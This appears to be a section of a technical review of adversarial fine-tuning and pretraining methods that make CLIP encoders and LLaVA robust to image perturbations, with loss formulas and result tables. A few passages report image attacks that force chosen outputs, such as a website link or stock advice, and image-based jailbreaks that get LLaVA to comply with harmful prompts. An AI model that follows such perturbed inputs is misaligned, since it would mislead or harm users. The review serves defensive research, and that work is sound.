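The first defence of this kind was TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is supervised adversarial training on ImageNet with CLIP's text vectors as the classifier. Let s be the image encoder, x′ the attacked image, y its correct class and uₖ the text vector for class k. The loss is

L = −log [ exp( cos(s(x′), u_y) ) / Σₖ exp( cos(s(x′), uₖ) ) ]

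Training changes only the image encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with TeCoA. First, its loss involves only the thousand ImageNet classes, so training can distort features that distinguish other classes. On Stanford Cars, a dataset for identifying car models, TeCoA training with perturbations of up to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy from 77.9% to 37.9%. Second, its cosine loss does not constrain the length of the feature vectors, and the resulting changes in length harm vision-language models.

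### FARE: keeping the original features

FARE needs neither labels nor text. It trains the encoder to lower the same squared distance that its attack raises:

L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖ s(x′) − s₀(x) ‖²

Here s₀ is the frozen original encoder, and its vector for the clean image is the target. No separate distillation loss is necessary because x′ can be the clean image itself, so the clean features are never further from the target than the worst attacked features.

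Schlarmann and colleagues ran FARE for two epochs on ImageNet with a ten-step attack, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. A rough count of passes through the model gives a similar figure. Two epochs cover about 2.6 million images, and ten attack steps plus one update make about 28 million passes. CLIP's original training ran for 32 epochs over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes.

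Their theorem on cosine similarity limits how far fine-tuning can shift zero-shot scores. An image's similarity to any text changes by at most twice the distance its vector moves, divided by the longer of the vector's old and new lengths. The proof starts by showing that the change in similarity is at most the distance between the two image vectors after scaling both to length 1. That distance is at most the sum of the original gap between the vectors and the difference in their lengths, divided by the longer length. The difference in lengths can't exceed the gap, which gives the factor of 2.

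For example, if the original vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 1, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.2. The true limit is about 0.1, because a move of 1 turns a vector of that length by less than six degrees. The same bound holds if the new vector comes from an attacked image.

The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, because a change of 0.2 could easily reverse the decision when the leading classes have close similarities. The measured distances are more informative. With both methods trained at 4/255, the mean squared distance from the original clean features on 500 ImageNet images was as follows.

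| Encoder | Clean images | Images attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA moves the features of clean images much further than FARE does, and even further than an attack moves FARE's features.

### Inside a vision-language model

Because FARE keeps the features close to the originals, a user can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5 on two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks. The attacker had access to the whole system and changed the image to make the generated text wrong. The table averages caption scores and answer accuracies together, so the averages are useful mainly for comparing rows.

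| Image encoder | Trained at | No attack | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE outperforms TeCoA in every column at the same training budget, by nearly ten points without an attack and by one to five points under attack. Even so, the most robust version loses more than half of its clean score when attacked at 4/255.

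The theorem doesn't cover this use of the encoder, because FARE's loss constrains a single vector summarizing the whole image, while LLaVA uses the features of all the patches from the second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues found that including all the patches in the loss took more memory and computation without improving the results. Robustness learned on the summary vector evidently carries over to the patch features, at least for captioning and question answering.

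Some attackers want a particular output instead of just a wrong one. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six target texts, such as a link to a website or advice to sell stocks, and tried to force each one on 25 images. With 10,000 attack steps and a budget of 4/255, they succeeded every time against the original CLIP and never against the FARE or TeCoA encoders trained at that budget. The number of steps affects the results. At 2/255, attacks on the original encoder succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 steps and 100% of the time with 10,000.

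A robust encoder gives less protection against jailbreaks, in which an altered image leads the model to comply with harmful requests. At an attack budget of 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 of 40 harmful prompts with the original CLIP and 23 with either robust encoder. But it complied with 12 to 14 even when the image was unaltered, and no image encoder can prevent that. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because better attacks may exist.

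### What preserving the features costs

On ImageNet, TeCoA is much more robust than FARE because it trains on the labels. When both are trained and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA scores 44.3% and FARE 33.3%. The 13 other datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used give a fairer comparison, because neither method trained on their labels. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy under the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

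| Network and training budget | Method | Clean (%) | Attacked at training budget (%) | Attacked at twice the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 1/255 | TeCoA | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 |
| ViT-B/32, 1/255 | FARE | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 |
| ViT-L/14, 2/255 | TeCoA | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| ViT-L/14, 2/255 | FARE | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | TeCoA | 54.2 | 31.9 | – |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | FARE | 61.1 | 32.4 | – |

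FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher than TeCoA's. Its robust accuracy equals TeCoA's at the perturbation budget used in training but is 6.5 points lower at twice that budget. One possible reason is that TeCoA's loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class and the others widens, while FARE's loss is lowest when the features match the original ones, however close together the classes lie. FARE's fixed target may also reduce robustness somewhat, as matching the teacher did in ProFeAT.

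FARE also preserves CLIP's features only for images somewhat like those in its training set. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy falls from 62.6% with the original CLIP to 18.3% with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, even lower than TeCoA's 22.5%.

Sim-CLIP, a later label-free method, uses a cosine loss to pull together the features of a clean and an attacked version of each image, much as SimSiam does with two augmented views. Dropping the fixed target gives the encoder more freedom to change, but the cosine loss again leaves the length of the feature vectors unconstrained.

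### Returning to CLIP's own training loss

TeCoA replaces CLIP's captions with a fixed list of class names. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that fine-tuning should instead resemble the original training as closely as possible. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million captioned images from LAION-400M, a public web collection. It perturbs all the images in a batch jointly, using PGD to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, and then trains the image encoder to match the perturbed images with their captions.

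Web captions are noisy, and the attacks can change image features a lot, so the full version of AdvFLYP adds two penalties. Both compare the fine-tuned encoder's output for an attacked image with its output for the clean image and with the original CLIP's output for the attacked image. One uses feature vectors, and the other uses probabilities over the captions in the batch.

The table shows results for ViT-B/32 averaged over 14 datasets, with a perturbation limit of 1/255 in both training and AutoAttack. PMG-AFT adds the penalty on probabilities to TeCoA.

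| Method | Fine-tuning data | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| FARE | ImageNet, no labels | 59.45 | 20.97 |
| TeCoA | ImageNet, class names | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet, class names | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | Web images and captions | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | Web images and captions | 55.84 | 37.74 |

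AdvFLYP has higher clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA. Using only the penalty on probabilities raises robust accuracy to 37.40%, while using only the penalty on features raises clean accuracy to 57.50%.

AdvFLYP changes both the loss and the data, and two further experiments help separate their effects. In one, Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with class names as captions. Robust accuracy was 31.23%, slightly lower than TeCoA's, so the loss alone doesn't help. False negatives may partly explain this. A batch of 256 images from a thousand equally common classes contains about 33 pairs from the same class, and the loss pushes each image away from the other's caption even though the captions are identical.

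In the other experiment, a vision-language model wrote a separate description of every ImageNet image. Fine-tuning on these descriptions with both penalties gave 36.93% robust accuracy, three points above PMG-AFT and less than a point below AdvFLYP. Most of AdvFLYP's gain in robustness therefore seems to come from pairing each image with its own text rather than from using web images.

Web images may matter more for clean accuracy. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP without adversarial attacks, training on 100,000 ImageNet images lowered average accuracy from 62.03% to 60.46%, while training on 100,000 web image-text pairs left it almost unchanged at 62.14%. Some of TeCoA's loss in clean accuracy may therefore come from its training data rather than from training for robustness.

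### Why FARE's results vary so much

Schlarmann and colleagues, who introduced FARE, found it as robust as TeCoA with the same network and budget, but in Xing and colleagues' comparison it is 11 points behind. The test datasets differ somewhat, though hardly enough to explain the gap.

The training settings differ more. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten attack steps and a learning rate of 0.00001, while Xing and colleagues used two steps and a learning rate ten times as high. A two-step attack may work especially poorly for FARE, because early in training its loss has almost no gradient near the clean image, whereas TeCoA's loss has a useful gradient from the first step. This is only a guess, since DeACL has the same problem at the start and lost little when its attack had two steps. But DeACL trains for 100 epochs, which gives its student much more time to move away from its starting point.

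FARE's low scores in comparisons that use two-step attacks are weak evidence against the method until someone runs it with two and ten steps in the same set-up. That test would show whether the smaller number of steps explains the low scores.

### Attacking several descriptions at once

Changing the text can also produce a stronger training attack. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, attacked images of six kinds of animal by lowering their similarity to the sentence "A photo of a" followed by the class name. The attack always lowered that similarity. But it lowered the images' similarity to richer descriptions of the animals in only 64.8% of cases, so it had partly exploited the wording of one sentence.

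The SAFT method has a language model describe what each class looks like. It keeps the five descriptions whose text vectors are closest to that of the class name, which removes most invented details. The attack then lowers the image's average similarity to all five, and training raises it again. Without this filtering, robust accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, an extension of TeCoA that uses the text to guide which parts of an image the encoder attends to. The table shows averages over 15 datasets for ViT-B/32 after training on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Training and attacks both used a perturbation limit of 1/255.

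| Method | Clean (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08 | 26.00 | 23.64 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42 | 27.54 | 26.69 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58 | 31.50 | 28.89 |
| SAFT | 55.27 | 35.35 | 30.06 |

SAFT leads TGA-ZSR by nearly four points under PGD but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack, the stronger test. It also needs about 40% more training time per epoch and 80% more memory.

TGA-ZSR's own robustness is in more serious doubt. When Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, it scored 37.93% under ten-step PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, a clear case of gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.89% under AutoAttack. The two groups used different training data, but neither paper explains why the method kept nearly all of its robustness under AutoAttack in Zhang's evaluation and almost none in Xing's. SAFT's robustness deserves an independent check because it uses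 TGA-ZSR's loss.

Zhang and colleagues also report that SAFT beats FARE by ten points under PGD with the larger ViT-L/14, but the table containing this result seems to have errors. On three datasets, SAFT's accuracy under attack is identical to its clean accuracy to two decimal places, and the stated average doesn't match the individual scores.

### Adding captions to FARE

AdvFLYP and SAFT aim mainly at classification. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, also try to protect captioning and question answering. Their method, DAFT, keeps FARE's loss and adds a term based on captions:

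L = max( cos(s(x′), u⁻) − cos(s(x′), u⁺) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖ s(x′) − s₀(x) ‖²

Here u⁺ is the text vector of the image's own caption, and u⁻ is the text vector of the other caption in the batch most similar to the attacked image. The first term is zero when the correct caption's similarity to the image exceeds the wrong caption's by at least 0.2. PGD raises the whole loss, so the attack is optimized both to displace the features and to make the wrong caption fit.

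Choosing a difficult wrong caption is essential. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar caption in the batch instead, average zero-shot accuracy at 2/255 fell from 38.9% to 0.2%. The encoder probably scores the correct caption above such an easy wrong one from the start, so it learns almost nothing from the caption term.

Every method was trained on COCO with ViT-L/14, using ten attack steps and perturbations of up to 4/255, and the resulting encoders were then put into LLaVA. Each table cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under attack at 4/255.

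| Method | Zero-shot classification (%) | Captioning (CIDEr) | Question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.4 / 16.5 | 64.7 / 20.9 | 43.0 / 21.3 |
| FARE | 58.3 / 21.6 | 82.7 / 30.6 | 48.1 / 23.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 / 23.0 | 80.8 / 32.7 | 47.5 / 24.5 |

DAFT scores one to two points higher than FARE under attack and about the same amount lower on clean images. Most of its robustness comes from FARE's loss, which alone gives a captioning score of 39.2 at 2/255, compared with 30.1 for the caption term alone and 41.5 for both together. In this set-up, captions alone are therefore a poor substitute for the original features, but adding them helps a little.

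These results also show how much TeCoA depends on its list of classes. COCO has only 80 categories, while ImageNet has 1,000. TeCoA's clean accuracy on Stanford Cars was 37.9% after training on ImageNet and 20.3% after training on COCO. FARE ignores classes, and its accuracy changed much less, from 63.8% with ImageNet to 61.9% with COCO.

### The text encoder

All of these methods keep the text encoder frozen. When Xing and colleagues trained it along with the image encoder in AdvFLYP, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.74% to 33.89% and clean accuracy fell from 55.84% to 53.81%. AutoAttack perturbs only the images here, so changing the text vectors mostly disturbs targets that were already good.

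A robust image encoder doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit the text. LEAF (2025) adversarially fine-tunes the text encoder so that small edits to a sentence, such as changed letters, move its vector less. It applies the idea behind FARE to text, and the resulting encoder works with a robust image encoder.

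## Adversarial pretraining on web-scale data

TeCoA, FARE and their successors make CLIP robust after ordinary pretraining, using about a million images. Two projects instead ran adversarial training from the start of pretraining, on more than a billion captioned web images. The main obstacle is compute, since even a three-step attack makes each training update take about four times as much of it.

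### Small images and weak attacks first

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced the compute needed for adversarial training with a method called AdvXL. It trains mostly on small images with weak attacks, then finishes with short stages on larger images with stronger attacks.

The compute a vision transformer needs depends mainly on the number of patches in each image. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels wide has 196 patches and one 112 pixels wide has 49. Using one attack step instead of three also halves the number of passes through the network, so a small image with a one-step attack takes about an eighth as much compute as a full-sized image with a three-step attack.

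Wang, Li and colleagues compared ways of shortening the input for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Every version finished with 20 epochs of adversarial training on full-sized images. All tests in their paper use a perturbation budget of 4/255 unless another is given.

| Images in the first stage | Relative compute | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size (224 pixels) | 1.00 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
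| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.50 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |
| Full size, one block of patches kept | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Full size, 75% of patches hidden at random | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |

Shrinking worked better than hiding patches at the same cost, probably because a small image still shows the whole scene.

The attack in the first stage can be very weak, as robust accuracy was 52.5% or 52.6% with one, two or three attack steps. The final stage matters far more, as the network pretrained on 112-pixel images had only 39.3% robust accuracy without it. BYORL, which has no such final stage, needed a strong attack in pretraining.

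### How AdvXL uses captions and labels

Web images have no class labels, so AdvXL trains on their captions with CLIP's contrastive loss. As in AdvFLYP, PGD perturbs the images to raise this loss, and the image encoder is trained to lower it. The text encoder stays frozen and comes from CLIPA, a method for training CLIP with less compute. The text encoder's size had little effect on robust accuracy, which was between 62.2% and 62.3% for the three sizes tested.

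AdvXL's image encoder starts from random weights, but its targets come from a text encoder already trained on clean images and captions. DeACL also takes fixed targets from a network that was not adversarially trained.

The largest model, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters, trained in three stages:

1. 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels, with a two-step attack. These come from DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of about 1.3 billion web images with captions, so the network saw each image about four times.
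2. 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels, with a three-step attack.
3. 6.4 million samples at 336 pixels.

The last two stages use ImageNet and its class labels. Their sample counts equal 30 and 5 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The model table in the code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), also lists both DataComp-1B and ImageNet as training data. The finished network is therefore a supervised ImageNet classifier pretrained with image captions.

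The ViT-g reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images. The best earlier network, a Swin-L trained on ImageNet alone, had 78.9% and 59.6%. The ViT-g also scored 70.4% against a kind of attack absent from its training, which limits the Euclidean size of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. The previous best was 56.2%.

The 71.0% was a record in 2024, but it is uncertain whether it still stands in late 2026. Recent work doesn't settle the question. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, took many of its robust ImageNet networks from a February 2025 RobustBench ranking.

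### Which kind of scale helped

Wang, Li and colleagues varied the size of the network, the data and the length of training, often more than one at a time. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations, using their method of counting.

| Network | Data besides ImageNet | First-stage samples (millions) | Compute | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
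| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2,560 | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5,120 | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

The second and fourth rows give the clearest evidence about data. They use the same network, compute and number of training samples, but ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many different images as ImageNet. Using it raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.0. Its finer labels may have helped too, since it has about 19,000 classes instead of 1,000.

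Larger networks need more data to be worth training. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy with ImageNet, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K.

The table can't isolate the effect of captions. Replacing ImageNet-21K with LAION-400M raised the ViT-L's robust accuracy by 3.9 points, but it also tripled the number of training samples and increased the number of distinct images about 30-fold.

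Scale also changed which architecture did best. On ImageNet alone, a convolutional ConvNeXt-B beat the ViT-B by 1.7 points under PGD-20, but with LAION-400M, the ViT-L beat a ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points. The poor robustness of vision transformers in the CIFAR-100 tests of DeACL and ProFeAT may therefore be partly due to the small dataset.

### ΔCLIP: robust training without ImageNet labels

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used a similar recipe to train a complete CLIP model, ΔCLIP, that can classify images zero-shot. They first trained the text encoder on clean data, then froze it. The attack and the image encoder's training both used CLIP's contrastive loss, as in AdvXL.

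They also added the captioning loss from CoCa, an earlier image-text model. This loss trains a decoder to predict each word of the caption from the image and the preceding words. They observed in early experiments that it improved both clean and robust performance, but their main results don't show by how much. Half of the captions came from the original web pages, and a model wrote the other half.

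All three stages use DataComp-1B.

| Stage | Image width (pixels) | Samples (millions) | Attack steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 5,120 | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 | 512 | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 | 128 | 4 | 8/255 |

The next table compares zero-shot accuracy with TeCoA and FARE, both fine-tuned at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy at 4/255 under two attacks like the first two in AutoAttack.

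| Dataset | Original CLIP (%) | TeCoA (%) | FARE (%) | ΔCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 / 0 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 / 0 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 63.3 / 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 / 0 | 78.4 / 29.7 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 95.1 / 68.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4 / 0 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
| EuroSAT | 61.4 / 0 | 22.5 / 6.5 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |

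ΔCLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, but its robust accuracy on ImageNet is about the same as the supervised Swin-L's 59.6%. However, the Swin-L figure comes from the full AutoAttack set and a different sample of images. On EuroSAT's satellite images, ΔCLIP is less robust than FARE, so web-scale training doesn't help everywhere.

The comparison with FARE can't show how much of the gain comes from adversarial pretraining, because the models differ in many other ways:

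- ΔCLIP uses a ViT-H/14 on images 336 pixels wide, while FARE uses the smaller ViT-L/14 on images 224 pixels wide.
- ΔCLIP learned from DataComp-1B and partly machine-written captions, while FARE started from OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from a private dataset.
- ΔCLIP's last stage trained against changes of up to 8/255, twice FARE's budget.

Training data alone can greatly affect clean accuracy. On Stanford Cars, an ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION-400M reaches 89.6%, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model of the same size.

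Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the loss in clean accuracy as small or absent, but they compare ΔCLIP with smaller non-robust models trained on other data. A ViT-H trained on the same data and schedule without adversarial attacks might do better on clean images, so the true loss is unknown.

### Adversarial instruction tuning

Most of ΔCLIP's robustness carries over to LLaVA. LLaVA learns to answer questions through instruction tuning, which trains it on images paired with questions and example answers. The loss is low when LLaVA gives each next word of the example answer a high probability.

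Wang, Xie and colleagues made this stage adversarial by using PGD to change the image so that the loss on the correct answer rises, then training the model to lower the loss on the changed image. They updated the language model with LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains only small added weight matrices, and updated the vision encoder at a twentieth of the usual learning rate.

The table compares captioning on COCO and question answering on VQAv2. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then under attack at 4/255 and 8/255.

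| Vision encoder and tuning | Captioning (CIDEr) | Question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| FARE | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned at 4/255 | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 | 73.8 / 64.9 / 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 |

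The encoder accounts for most of the improvement over FARE. Adversarial tuning at 4/255 raises scores under attack by 3 to 5 points and lowers scores on clean images by 1 to 4. Tuning at 8/255 raises question-answering scores under the stronger attack by 11 points, but the clean scores fall by 5 and 11 points.

Adversarial tuning also helps against attacks meant to make the model produce a particular sentence. With perturbations of up to 16/255, these attacks succeeded 65% of the time against LLaVA with FARE's encoder, 26.7% with TeCoA's and 3.3% with the version of ΔCLIP tuned at 8/255. TeCoA's low rate is partly misleading, since its captions often have little to do with the image even when the attack fails.

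When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried adversarial tuning with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model's performance collapsed completely. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found much the same in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. With ordinary CLIP, adversarial tuning lowered LLaVA's average clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8 and its question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and left the model with almost no robustness.

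The likely reason is the same one that an adversarially trained linear layer fails on a frozen ordinary encoder. If the attacker can change the features almost at will, the features carry little information about the image, and the language model may learn to rely on the question alone. Malik and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in this experiment. Wang, Xie and colleagues let it change slowly, but that evidently wasn't enough.

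The two papers disagree on whether to update a robust encoder during tuning. Malik and colleagues found that updating it lowered the captioning score under their strongest attack from 43.5 to 35.1, so they advise keeping it frozen. Wang, Xie and colleagues gained robustness while updating theirs, but they did not report a version with a frozen encoder. A frozen ΔCLIP might have done better, or their low learning rate may have limited the damage from updating it.

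### Comparing robust encoders inside LLaVA

Malik and colleagues also compared a wider range of encoders in LLaVA. They retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at 336 pixels and included AdvXLCLIP, a version of AdvXL that skips the ImageNet stages after web-scale pretraining. Its "L" model is the same size as FARE's, which removes one confound in the ΔCLIP comparison. They don't list ΔCLIP among the encoders.

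The table averages scores over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. Each cell gives the clean score, then the score at 8/255 under a strong attack that uses several correct answers as targets.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captioning (CIDEr) | Question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 0 |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, no labels | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
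| Sim-CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, no labels | 85.6 / 11.2 | 46.4 / 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6 / 10.1 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | Web captions, then ImageNet labels | 82.9 / 32.9 | 44.6 / 21.3 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | Web captions, then ImageNet labels | 85.7 / 34.4 | 45.8 / 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP ViT-L | Web captions | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP is far more robust than FARE at the same size, so ΔCLIP's larger network probably doesn't explain all of its lead over FARE. The same-size comparison may still favour AdvXLCLIP, because LLaVA's other parts were trained on AdvXLCLIP's features. Malik and colleagues describe FARE, by contrast, as a plug-and-play encoder, which suggests that they swapped it into an existing LLaVA, though the paper isn't entirely clear on this.

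The ImageNet stages that give AdvXL its high classification score make it perform worse in LLaVA. AdvXLCLIP, which omits those stages, averages 100.0 on clean captioning and 44.2 under attack with a ViT-H, compared with 82.9 and 32.9 for AdvXL's ViT-H. The loss is greatest on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. Clean accuracy there drops from 42.3% to 21.0% when the ImageNet stages are included. Classifying ImageNet's thousand categories rarely requires reading, so fine-tuning may discard that ability.

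Malik and colleagues also propose a low-compute test for choosing an encoder before training LLaVA with it. They fit a linear map from the robust encoder's features to CLIP's, then measure zero-shot accuracy under attack. AdvXL's encoders did much better on this test than networks adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, and later did better in LLaVA too. But the test may favour AdvXL, because AdvXL learned from the vectors of a CLIP-style text encoder.

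They conclude that adversarial pretraining on images and text is the critical factor and that scale without text isn't enough. Their evidence for the second claim is the ViT-B/16, a smaller network trained on about a thousandth as many images as DataComp-1B contains. None of their encoders had adversarial pretraining on web-scale images without text, so the second claim remains untested.

### What web-scale training costs

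AdvXL's ViT-g used about 12 times as much compute as the Swin-L whose record it beat. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training ViT-g on full-sized images with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more compute than it did. A rough count of image patches and passes through the network gives the same figure if full-sized images are 336 pixels wide, but only about nine times if they are 224. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training such models takes thousands of days on a single chip.

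Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Its three stages used about 18 billion passes through the image encoder, mostly on small images. Adjusted for the number of patches, that equals about 7 billion passes on images 224 pixels wide, fewer than the 12.8 billion used to train the original CLIP. Using small images thus offset the extra passes needed for the attacks, although ΔCLIP's network is larger and the count excludes training its text encoder.

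FARE needed only about 28 million passes, while ΔCLIP needed about 260 times as many, on a larger network. FARE also depends on someone else having already pretrained CLIP. Adversarial instruction tuning takes much less compute than pretraining. The version at 8/255 took a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

### Scale or captions?

Captions help even when the number of images stays the same. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) had a model write a detailed caption for each ImageNet image. They then measured how different attacks change the similarity between an image and its text in CLIP's feature space.

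| Attack | Similarity to class name | Similarity to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA's, on class names | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE's, on image features | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| FARE's plus captions | 0.171 | 0.091 |

An attack on class names leaves much of the caption's meaning intact, so a network trained against it may not learn to protect the rest of that meaning. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with the combined attack gave the highest average robustness on 16 other datasets. Average clean accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. The AdvFLYP experiments with captioned ImageNet images support the same conclusion.

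The amount of data also matters. Xing and colleagues report that AdvFLYP's performance rises steadily as they add captioned web images. Training on ImageNet-21K without captions also improved AdvXL.

In fine-tuning experiments, captions have usually added only a few points, whereas AdvXLCLIP's captioning score under attack is more than three times FARE's. Fine-tuning starts from a CLIP encoder already trained on 400 million captions, so these experiments can't measure what captions contribute from the start of training. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that scale matters more than captions.

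Captions may avoid the conflict between self-supervised and adversarial training instead of resolving it. An image and its caption already form a positive pair, so the network doesn't need two heavily distorted views. Captions also bring the training task closer to classification, and fixed text vectors prevent collapse. If this is why AdvXL and ΔCLIP work, we can infer little from their success about whether a billion images without text would be enough.

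The missing experiment would train the same network on the same web images with the same attack and compute, changing only the source of the targets. The targets would be captions in one version, features from a frozen self-supervised teacher in another (as in DeACL), and a second view of the image in the third (as in ACL). Repeating all three with one million, 100 million and a billion images would distinguish between the two explanations. If scale removes the conflict, the versions without text should catch up with the captioned version as the data grow. If captions matter instead, the gap should remain.

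A further version should use attacks only in the final stages. In MIMIR, the pretraining attack added little to ordinary masked pretraining. Neither AdvXL nor ΔCLIP compares training with and without attacks in the long first stage, so it is unknown how much robustness those attacks add.
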